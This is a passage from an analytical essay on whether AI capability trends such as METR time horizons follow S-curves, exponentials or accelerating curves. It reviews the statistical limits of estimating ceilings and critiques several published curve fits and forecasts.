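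The growth rate is much easier to estimate than the ceiling. In *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022), 22 simulated measurements from the first five days of a tumour's growth determined its growth rate but not its maximum size. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling when the data stopped in the middle of the curve, but those data estimated the growth rate and starting size better than the same number of points spread over the whole curve.

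Ge and colleagues have fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons. A logistic curve with a distant enough ceiling fits as well as an exponential, so METR goes slightly too far in calling the logistic a poor fit on the grounds that growth shows no sign of slowing.

### What happened with real S-curves

*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994) reports about 35,000 logistic fits to simulated data, with different amounts of noise and different stretches of the curve. Its rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error in the estimated ceiling will be under 20%, with 90% confidence. A scatter of 0.5 doublings is an error of about 40%, so the imagined series would not meet the accuracy condition even at its inflection point. The rule also assumes that the process is logistic,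 and an analyst can't check whether the data cover half the curve without already knowing the ceiling.

Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, drew on at least 15,000 further fits and warned that fitting programs tend to put the ceiling too low. To compensate, Modis fitted each series several times with different weights and kept the highest ceiling. Even so, a forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. Sandberg and colleagues describe a related bias in a simulated epidemic, where the fitted inflection date stayed close to the forecast date until the real inflection arrived. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection, so early estimates of the ceiling tended towards twice the current value. If a logistic fit to AI data places the inflection at the present, an analyst should therefore first suspect that the fitting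 method produced that result.

Other fits have instead overestimated the final level. *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting* (Tátrai and Várallyay, 2020) fitted an S-curve to the first 10 days of finished outbreaks in Chinese provinces, then to the first 11, and so on. With around 10 days of data, the predicted final number of cases was usually 10 to 50 times too high.

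Their forecasts for unfinished outbreaks suggest one reason why the errors go in both directions. On 27 March 2020, Eritrea had 6 cases and a fitted ceiling of 999, Greenland had 10 cases and a ceiling of 990, and Barbados had 24 cases and a ceiling of 980. The ceilings are so similar across unrelated outbreaks that they probably reflect the fitting program's starting value. When the likelihood is nearly flat, the program can stop at almost any value, so no fixed correction will repair the result.

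The last data point also mattered as much in practice as in the worked example. Faranda, Pérez Castillo and colleagues (2020) found in *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* that estimates of final COVID-19 totals depended crucially on the last count before daily infections peaked. In *On the uncertainty of real-time predictions of epidemic growths*, Alberti and Faranda (2020) moved the last count in each series up and down by 30%, or 0.4 to 0.5 doublings. For China, the resulting forecasts varied widely when based on the first week of data but little when based on the first 30 days, by which time the outbreak was past its peak.

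### Spain's epidemic in March 2020

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, asked whether anyone could have forecast the peak of Spain's first COVID-19 wave. They added a group of people in lockdown to a standard epidemic model and fitted it to daily data up to 29 March 2020. Their Bayesian method produced a range of possible futures with a probability for each.

Growth in Spain's epidemic had already slowed by 29 March, when the data ended, but only 26% of the forecast's possible futures contained a peak. The 95% range ran from an epidemic that flattened to one that kept growing exponentially. The number of active cases peaked around 18 April, but Spain had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, so the peak doesn't prove the forecast wrong.

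Noise caused only part of the uncertainty. Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise with complete, error-free data from a simulated epidemic that lockdown slowed but did not stop. The forecasts still varied widely, and 3% of them wrongly showed the lockdown bringing the epidemic under control. In the real epidemic, even after the peak, the date when Spain would fall below 1,000 active cases was uncertain by about three months.

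The simulated epidemic also shows that growth can slow sharply without approaching a ceiling. With the published parameters, cases at first double every 1.7 days. As lockdown takes effect, the curve bends for weeks and then settles into a new exponential that doubles every 31 days. The growth rate has fallen by about 95%, but cases keep growing until the virus runs out of people to infect. While the curve is bending, the early data look much the same whether cases are about to peak or to continue growing exponentially at a slower rate. A capability series could bend in the same way if, for example, developers' computing power started to grow more slowly.

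### S-curves that bend at other heights

So far the calculations have assumed that the S-curve is logistic. *A closer look at parameter identifiability* (2023), a study of tumour growth, uses a more general formula, Richards' curve, in which the growth rate is proportional to

1 − (y/L)^α

The logistic curve is the case α = 1. The inflection point, where y grows fastest, is at (1 + α)^(−1/α) of the ceiling. That is 50% for the logistic curve and 70% for α = 5. As α approaches zero, the curve approaches the Gompertz curve, whose inflection point is at 37%. As α grows without limit, the curve approaches exponential growth that doesn't slow until it reaches the ceiling, where it stops.

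Gompertz and logistic curves differ in how early they visibly slow. On a Gompertz curve, the growth rate is proportional to log(L/y), where y is the current value and L is the ceiling, so the rate halves as y rises from 1% to 10% of the ceiling. On a logistic curve, it falls only from 99% to 90% of its initial value over the same range. Many doublings at a steady pace are therefore strong evidence against a Gompertz curve. If the pace fell by at most a fifth over 12 doublings, a Gompertz ceiling would have to be more than 100 trillion times the latest value, but the same trend is compatible with a logistic ceiling only a few times the latest value.

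Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of S-curves, each of which is exactly exponential until it reaches half its ceiling and only then starts to slow. Below that point, even unlimited noise-free measurements could not distinguish one ceiling from another. Three noise-free points would determine a logistic curve, including its ceiling, but only because the analyst has assumed that the slowdown follows the logistic formula, which the early data cannot test.

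### Successive S-curves

Individual technologies may level off while the overall trend continues. Suppose a new method arrives every year. Each one at first doubles its contribution every two months and then levels off at a ceiling eight times as high as the last one's. With t in years, the total is

y(t) = Σ 8ⁱ / (1 + 64^(−(t − i)))

where i numbers the methods. Every term is a logistic curve that goes from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in about a year. Yet the total grows by three doublings a year and never departs from a straight line by more than about 0.05 doublings. With ordinary noise, nobody could see the separate curves in the total. An analyst who studied only the newest method could correctly find that it was levelling off and wrongly conclude that the total would too.

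The waves are easier to see when new methods arrive less regularly. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, studied transistors per square millimetre on the densest Fairchild or Intel chip of each year from 1959 to 2013. They identified six waves. In each, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. They compared the fits using AIC corrected for small samples, on which lower is better. Two exponentials in sequence scored −26, two S-curves −40 and six S-curves −46.

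The evidence for exactly six waves is weaker than it looks from these scores, because Burg and Ausubel first searched the data for flat stretches and then fitted waves around them. Still, someone who fitted a single S-curve during one of those flat stretches could have made a convincing case for a plateau, and the next wave would then have exceeded the estimated ceiling.

Forecasts of the human population failed in this way. According to *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*, the biologist Raymond Pearl and others fitted logistic curves and predicted a series of maximum populations, all of which the world passed. According to *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth*, Pearl and his colleague Lowell Reed suggested that a new limit can replace the old one well before growth reaches it, so no plateau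 appears.

### Scores with a known ceiling

A benchmark score has a known ceiling, apart from the effect of broken tasks, so the analyst has to estimate only the growth rate and the inflection date.

However, a bounded score can level off while an unbounded one keeps growing. If time horizons grow exponentially and β stays the same, accuracy on tasks of any one length follows a logistic curve exactly. The curve has a ceiling of 100%, and its inflection point is the date when the time horizon equals that length.

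Time horizons and the ECI have no such built-in maximum. A ceiling for them has to come from a real constraint, not from a statistical fit. Modis similarly says that anyone making a logistic forecast should be able to name what is growing and the limited resource it competes for.

### What narrows the range of ceilings

An independent limit on an input can provide a ceiling, or at least a bound. In an epidemic, infections cannot exceed the population. For AI, suppose each doubling of time horizon required three times as much training computation, and electricity supplies limited that computation to 100 times today's amount. Time horizons could then double only log(100)/log(3), or 4.2, more times, which would take 17 months at the current pace. If each doubling required only twice as much computation, they could double 6.6 times. The bound is therefore only as reliable as the estimated link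 between input and capability, and more efficient training methods would change that link.

Knowing the growth rate in advance should also help, although Sandberg and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence for this. They took five noisy points from before the inflection of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and repeated the fit 500 times. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. But their Bayesian method started by treating all ceilings from 0 to 2 as equally likely, so its average estimate would have been 1, the correct value, even without any data.

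Data from after the inflection point help most. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* reconstructs the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, whose second wave had its inflection point on 24 May. Data up to 25 May gave an estimated final size of 223 cases for that wave (interval 200 to 247). Data up to 6 June gave 248.5 (interval 247 to 250). Twelve more days of data made the interval about 15 times narrower, and the later estimate lay just outside the earlier interval. The study could identify the outbreak's turning points only 5 to 10 days after they happened.

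Combining several related series can reveal a bend that one series would miss. If four independent series all followed the same curve as the 24 monthly releases, the power to detect the bend at the inflection point would rise from 19% to 57%. Series from different AI developers would add less, because the developers share benchmarks, chips and research ideas.

Finished series can also help show how far to trust a fit to an unfinished one, provided the two are alike. Tátrai and Várallyay concluded from the Chinese outbreaks that a forecast becomes reliable once the fitted ceiling is less than three times the latest count. Their forecast for Brazil on 27 March 2020 met this criterion, with a predicted final total of 5,288 cases, 1.55 times the count at the time. Brazil went on to record millions. They had assumed that testing and behaviour would stay the same, and the Chinese outbreaks had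 ended under strict controls that Brazil did not have.

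## Comparing growth curves on real AI data

Early data can't determine the height of a ceiling, but forecasters still have to choose a curve. Several analysts have fitted S-curves, exponentials and faster-than-exponential curves to METR's time horizons and reached opposite conclusions, partly because they measured goodness of fit differently.

### Four ways to compare curves

The simplest measure of fit is in-sample error, the average squared distance between a curve and the scores used to fit it. This measure favours curves with more coefficients. A curve with as many coefficients as there are AI models in the data could pass through every point and still be useless for forecasting.

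AIC and BIC correct for this by charging for each coefficient. AIC charges too little when the series is short, so statisticians often use a corrected version:

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1)

Here n is the number of AI models and k is the number of coefficients, including the scatter. With 15 AI models, adding a ceiling to an exponential raises the penalty by 2 points under AIC, 2.7 under BIC and 3.8 under AICc. All three criteria are still based on in-sample error, so they go wrong if the analyst has misjudged how the scatter varies along the series.

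Leave-one-out scoring needs no such penalty. The analyst removes one observation, refits the curve, predicts the removed value, and repeats this for every observation. But in trend data, most of the removed points lie between other points, so the method mainly tests how well a curve interpolates.

What the analyst leaves out also matters. METR's data contain nearly 6,000 pairs of an AI model and a task, but only 26 AI models. Removing one task result barely tests a growth curve, because the same AI model's other results still show how capable it is. Nguyen and Fithian left out whole families of tasks, which suited their question of how success falls with task length. Their fit did not use release dates, and they do not dispute the exponential growth that appears when they plot the results by date.

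The remaining method is to fit each curve up to a cutoff date, predict the scores of later AI models, then move the cutoff forward and repeat. This suits short series best, because curves that fit past scores about equally well soon diverge. For example, the exponential that nearly matched the seven scores from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 128 hours is 0.9 doublings above that curve six months after the last score, and 1.9 doublings above it after a year. But a short series allows few separate tests. Two years of data allow only four six-month forecasts that don't overlap, and forecasts from neighbouring cutoffs tend to be right or wrong together.

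### A sigmoid with its inflection in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid (logistic) curve to the 15 AI models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They chose the curve's ceiling, growth rate and inflection date to minimise the average squared error in the time horizon. The fitted inflection date was 6 June 2025, eight months before they posted the paper, and they conclude that progress since o1-preview lies on the nearly straight middle part of an S-curve.

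That date implies a low ceiling, since a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* lists time horizons of 92 minutes for o3, released seven weeks before that date, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released a month after it. The curve was therefore at about 100 minutes in June 2025, and its ceiling is about three and a half hours.

Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. With time horizons in minutes, these correspond to typical errors of 5 and 18 minutes.

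### Errors in minutes and errors in doublings

Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to minimise squared errors in minutes, whereas METR had fitted its exponential to minimise squared errors in the logarithm of the time horizon. Scoring both curves in minutes therefore favours the sigmoid.

Repeating both fits with METR's published time horizons gives nearly the same errors, 28 and 354. Fitting the exponential in minutes as well reduces its error to about 90, so the fitting method accounts for about four-fifths of the published gap.

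The sigmoid still fits better when error is measured in minutes, with an error of 27 against 90, and its AICc would be about 14 points lower. But measuring error in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the largest time horizons. A 20% error is 27 minutes for GPT-5 and less than one minute for GPT-4, so after squaring, GPT-5's error counts over 1,000 times as much. The fitted sigmoid can therefore miss the early AI models badly with almost no effect on the total error. In the repeated fit, it gives GPT-4 a time horizon of about 15 seconds instead of four minutes, and GPT-2 less than a thousandth of a second instead of the roughly two seconds METR measured.

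The sigmoid fits the latest AI models more closely than the measurements justify. An error of 5 minutes at GPT-5's level is 0.05 doublings, while the standard error of a single time horizon is about 0.6 doublings. Much of the sigmoid's advantage comes from fitting small differences among the last four AI models.

That advantage disappears when both curves are fitted to the logarithms of the data. The last four AI models (o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) lie 25% to 50% above the exponential. The recent data bend upwards on this scale, so the best-fitting logistic curve has no ceiling.

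The result also depended on where the series stopped. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast episode from 3 January, gives Opus 4.5's time horizon as 4 hours 50 minutes, well above the sigmoid's ceiling. Adding this one AI model to the 15 and refitting the curve, with time horizons measured in minutes, removes the ceiling.

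### Base ability and reasoning ability

Ge and colleagues know that a curve fit can't settle the question alone, so they also propose a reason for a plateau. In their account, a base AI model's ability and its trained ability to reason step by step are separate technologies that multiply each other:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Base ability, b, and reasoning ability, r, are both sigmoids, and r applies only to reasoning models. Ge and colleagues fitted this model directly to the passes and failures on METR's tasks. They estimated the inflection point at 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this reading, base ability began to level off just as reasoning became the main source of growth, and growth will stop unless another breakthrough of similar size arrives.

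They also tried other forms for b and r. The mean squared error was 204 with sigmoids, 512 with flexible splines and 2,875 with exponentials, and they conclude from this that sigmoid growth is more plausible. These errors are weak evidence for that conclusion. If γ₂ is close to zero, the version with exponentials becomes an ordinary exponential, and METR's ordinary exponential had an error of only 340. So the error of 2,875 probably arises because the curve was fitted to passes and failures and then scored in minutes.

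The paper also proves that the product of k sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points at first grows k times as fast as a single sigmoid, slows at each inflection point, and levels off after the last. On a logarithmic scale, the product's growth steadily slows, whereas METR's series sped up in 2024. The fitted version can speed up only because reasoning switches on partway through.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two-part account assumes an eventual plateau. If two technologies each have a ceiling, their combined growth must eventually level off, whatever the data look like. Ge and colleagues leave it to people who know the field to judge whether a third technology will arrive.

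Their stated aim is only to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. They add that they judged every curve on the data used to fit it, that their own curves have more coefficients than METR's, that comparing errors across different fitting methods is unfair, and that nobody has tested the assumption that the two abilities multiply. In the abstract, however, they go further and say that the data do not support exponential growth even over shorter periods. *Position* (2026), the later version for the machine-learning conference ICML, turns the question in the original title into a statement, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. It keeps the original aim and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The analysis supports the claim that a plateau was possible, but not the claim in the new title.

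### The curves against later AI models

METR rejects logistic curves because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and because small changes in early data produce very different ceilings, as with the three-and-a-half-hour ceiling that vanished. In its published comparison of curves, which covered AI models up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

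Later releases allow a fairer test. The first two rows below extend the repeated fits to the 15 AI models. The third starts from GPT-5 and uses the 131-day doubling time since 2023 that METR published in January 2026. The last column gives each curve's value on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues reported their results.

| Time horizon in hours | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Best public AI model (November 2026) |
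|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid fitted in minutes | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Exponential fitted in logarithms | 2.2 | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| From GPT-5, doubling every 131 days | 4.1 | 6.0 | 28 |
| Measured | 4.8 | 12 | 27 |

The sigmoid's ceiling was clearly too low. Opus 4.6 came out on the date printed on the preprint, and Cotra's 95% interval for it starts at 5.3 hours, which is above the ceiling.

The long-run exponential did no better on the two Claude models, and by November it was too low by a factor of 3.5. The faster trend since 2023 did best, but its near-perfect match in the last column is partly luck, because the error bars are wide and METR had moved to harder tasks.

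The two-part curve allows slightly more growth. Ge and colleagues report that it stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, when that exponential reaches 4.7 hours. Both sigmoids have passed their inflection points by then, so each can at most double, which limits the time horizon to about 19 hours. The measured 27 hours exceeds that limit, but by less than the usual measurement error.

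### Expecting a trend to last as long again

Scott Alexander, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), ranks the sigmoid fit first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". The runners-up are solar power forecasts that repeatedly showed growth levelling off in the year they were made, and United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates flattening. Alexander accepts that every exponential must end eventually, but argues that this is no reason to expect the end at the moment of the analysis.

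Alexander thinks that the best forecast comes from understanding the process, as when an engineer works out the top speed of a ramjet. Without such understanding, the default should be Lindy's Law, which says that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted already. The reasoning is that an observer is unlikely to arrive just before the end. If every point in the trend's life is equally likely to be the present, then after T years, the chance that it lasts at least s more years is

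P = T / (T + s)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so T is seven years. The median remaining time is then also seven years, and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

The answer depends heavily on the starting date. As Alexander words the rule, the count starts from the last time the trend changed shape. The ECI sped up in about April 2024, roughly two years before the essay appeared, and counting from then raises the chance of a change within two years from 22% to about 50%. That change could also be another speed-up. The rule is still a useful check on claims of an imminent plateau that give no reason, but it is too imprecise to show that a plateau is unlikely.

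### A hyperbola with the same flaw

A few months before the sigmoid, the same flaw in fitting had produced the opposite conclusion. In *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* (2025), a post on LessWrong, Valentin2026 fitted METR's data up to GPT-5 with a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date:

h = A / (t₁ − t)^q

Here t₁ is the date of the singularity and q sets how abruptly the curve rises. With q = 1, the mean squared error was a third of the exponential's, and larger values of q fitted even better. The fitted date of the singularity ranged from late 2025 for q = 1 to November 2026 for q = 3.

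Another user, gjm, read the published code and found that it fitted the hyperbola in raw time and the exponential in logarithms. When both were fitted in raw time, the exponential had a total error of 0.107, against 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. Valentin2026 checked this, agreed, and put a correction at the top of the post. All the dates for q up to 3 have now passed, and METR's latest time horizons are still finite.

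Fitting curves in raw time gives the last few AI models most of the influence, so it favors whichever flexible curve happens to follow them. In August 2025, the hyperbola followed them closely enough to beat an exponential fitted in logarithms, but not one fitted in raw time. After GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was added, the sigmoid beat both.

The choice of measure can also change which growth curve the data favor. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* judges AI models against the success rate that people achieve, instead of a fixed 50%. On that measure, time horizons have risen much more steeply, and the data more strongly support faster-than-exponential growth.

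### Four shapes that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) avoided mismatched fits by estimating the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI model together in one Bayesian model. The statistical model lets ability follow one of four shapes over time. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in time horizon. A quadratic allows acceleration, a power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve has a ceiling.

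The leave-one-out scores of the four shapes differed by at most about six points, which Moss treats as a tie. Such scores usually leave out one task result at a time, which is a weak test of growth and partly explains the tie. The forecasts differ much more. These are the average dates, with 95% intervals, at which AI models would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person a month or 125 years. The 125-year threshold comes from a forecast of when AI will automate coding.

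| Shape of ability | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

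Each interval is calculated as if its growth curve had the correct shape, so it leaves out the largest uncertainty, the choice of shape. The intervals are also too narrow because Moss treated the human times as exact.

The power law could have bent downwards, but the fit favoured an upward bend, so Moss found no support for growth slower than exponential. A version with a singularity was uninformative because the estimated date of the singularity hardly moved from Moss's initial assumption.

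One of the METR staff who replied in the comments pointed out that the main analysis left out METR's older data, which go back to GPT-2, and guessed that only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period well. Moss then refitted all four shapes to the full data, and the scores were even closer, within about three points of each other. However, the older AI models put a kink in the series that no single smooth curve follows well.

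Korenblit later fitted two straight lines to the data. The break fell in early 2024, and the later slope was more than seven times the earlier one. A method that weights curves by how well they predict gave the two lines 64% of the weight and a single line 36%, which Korenblit calls "a lean, not a clear win". In Epoch AI's analysis of record time horizons, the later slope was only 1.4 times the earlier one, so the size of the speed-up is very uncertain even if the break is real.

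The rest of the exchange concerned time horizons at 80% success. Moss had argued that METR overstates them about tenfold because its figure applied to a task of typical difficulty for its length, while a random task of that length may be much harder. METR staff answered that they fit their curve to all tasks of each length, so it already reflects the variation in difficulty. Moss withdrew the claim about METR's method, but not the lower estimates. For a model that was probably Opus 4.5, METR estimated 42 minutes and Moss estimated about 5.

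A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian version and got 80% time horizons about twice as long as METR's. These results probably differed from Moss's because the two analyses treated tasks without a measured human time differently. METR had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The difference in treatment matters little for a claim about slowing, because it mostly shifts all time horizons together without changing the slope.

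### Epoch AI's test on unseen data

Epoch AI's study of April 2026 made the most systematic comparison, and it judged curves by how well they predicted later AI models. It used four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index of mathematical ability, built from the results on individual questions in several benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which AI models write machine-learning code

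For each measure, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways: records only, flagship releases, records carried forward daily, and records interpolated daily. It then fitted eight curves to each version: a straight line, separate lines for reasoning models and other AI models, a line with at most one break, and five smooth accelerating curves ranging from a very gentle bend to a hyperbola.

Epoch AI fitted the curves to the data up to a starting cutoff, then moved the cutoff forward one observation at a time. It had chosen in advance to rank the curves by their typical error over the six months after each cutoff. To check how robust each ranking was, it dropped single AI models, or blocks of a tenth of the daily values, and looked at whether another curve ranked first. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best curves. Epoch AI describes this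 as an approximate technique, not a formal test.

The separate lines for reasoning and other models gave the best overall predictions on the ECI, time horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI does not give a precise growth rate. The conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

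The evidence for acceleration is good, but it comes from fewer independent tests than the number of cutoffs suggests. The first cutoff for the ECI was June 2024, and fewer than four separate six-month forecast periods fit between then and the study's publication. The winning curve also benefits from hindsight, since nobody could have fitted a separate trend to reasoning models before September 2024. Several other changes came at about the same time, including more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning, so splitting the data by model type does not isolate a cause.

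On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark may reward skills that developers have not concentrated on, because AI models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. The three measures that sped up cover mainly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train on the results. Progress on other work may not have accelerated. But the WeirdML series was short, and its first cutoff was January 2025. That leaves at most two separate six-month forecasts, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate speed-up.

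None of the eight curves can level off. Epoch AI allowed the five smooth curves to bend only upwards, and the two made of straight lines could show a lower slope after a break but not an approach to a ceiling. This hardly matters for the three measures that sped up, because an S-curve would have had little advantage on data that bend upwards. It matters more for WeirdML, where the straight line came out best but only the two curves with breaks could have shown a slowdown. A gradual slowdown would probably have produced the same result. Epoch AI could have tested for one with the same data by letting the quadratic bend downwards and adding a logistic curve.
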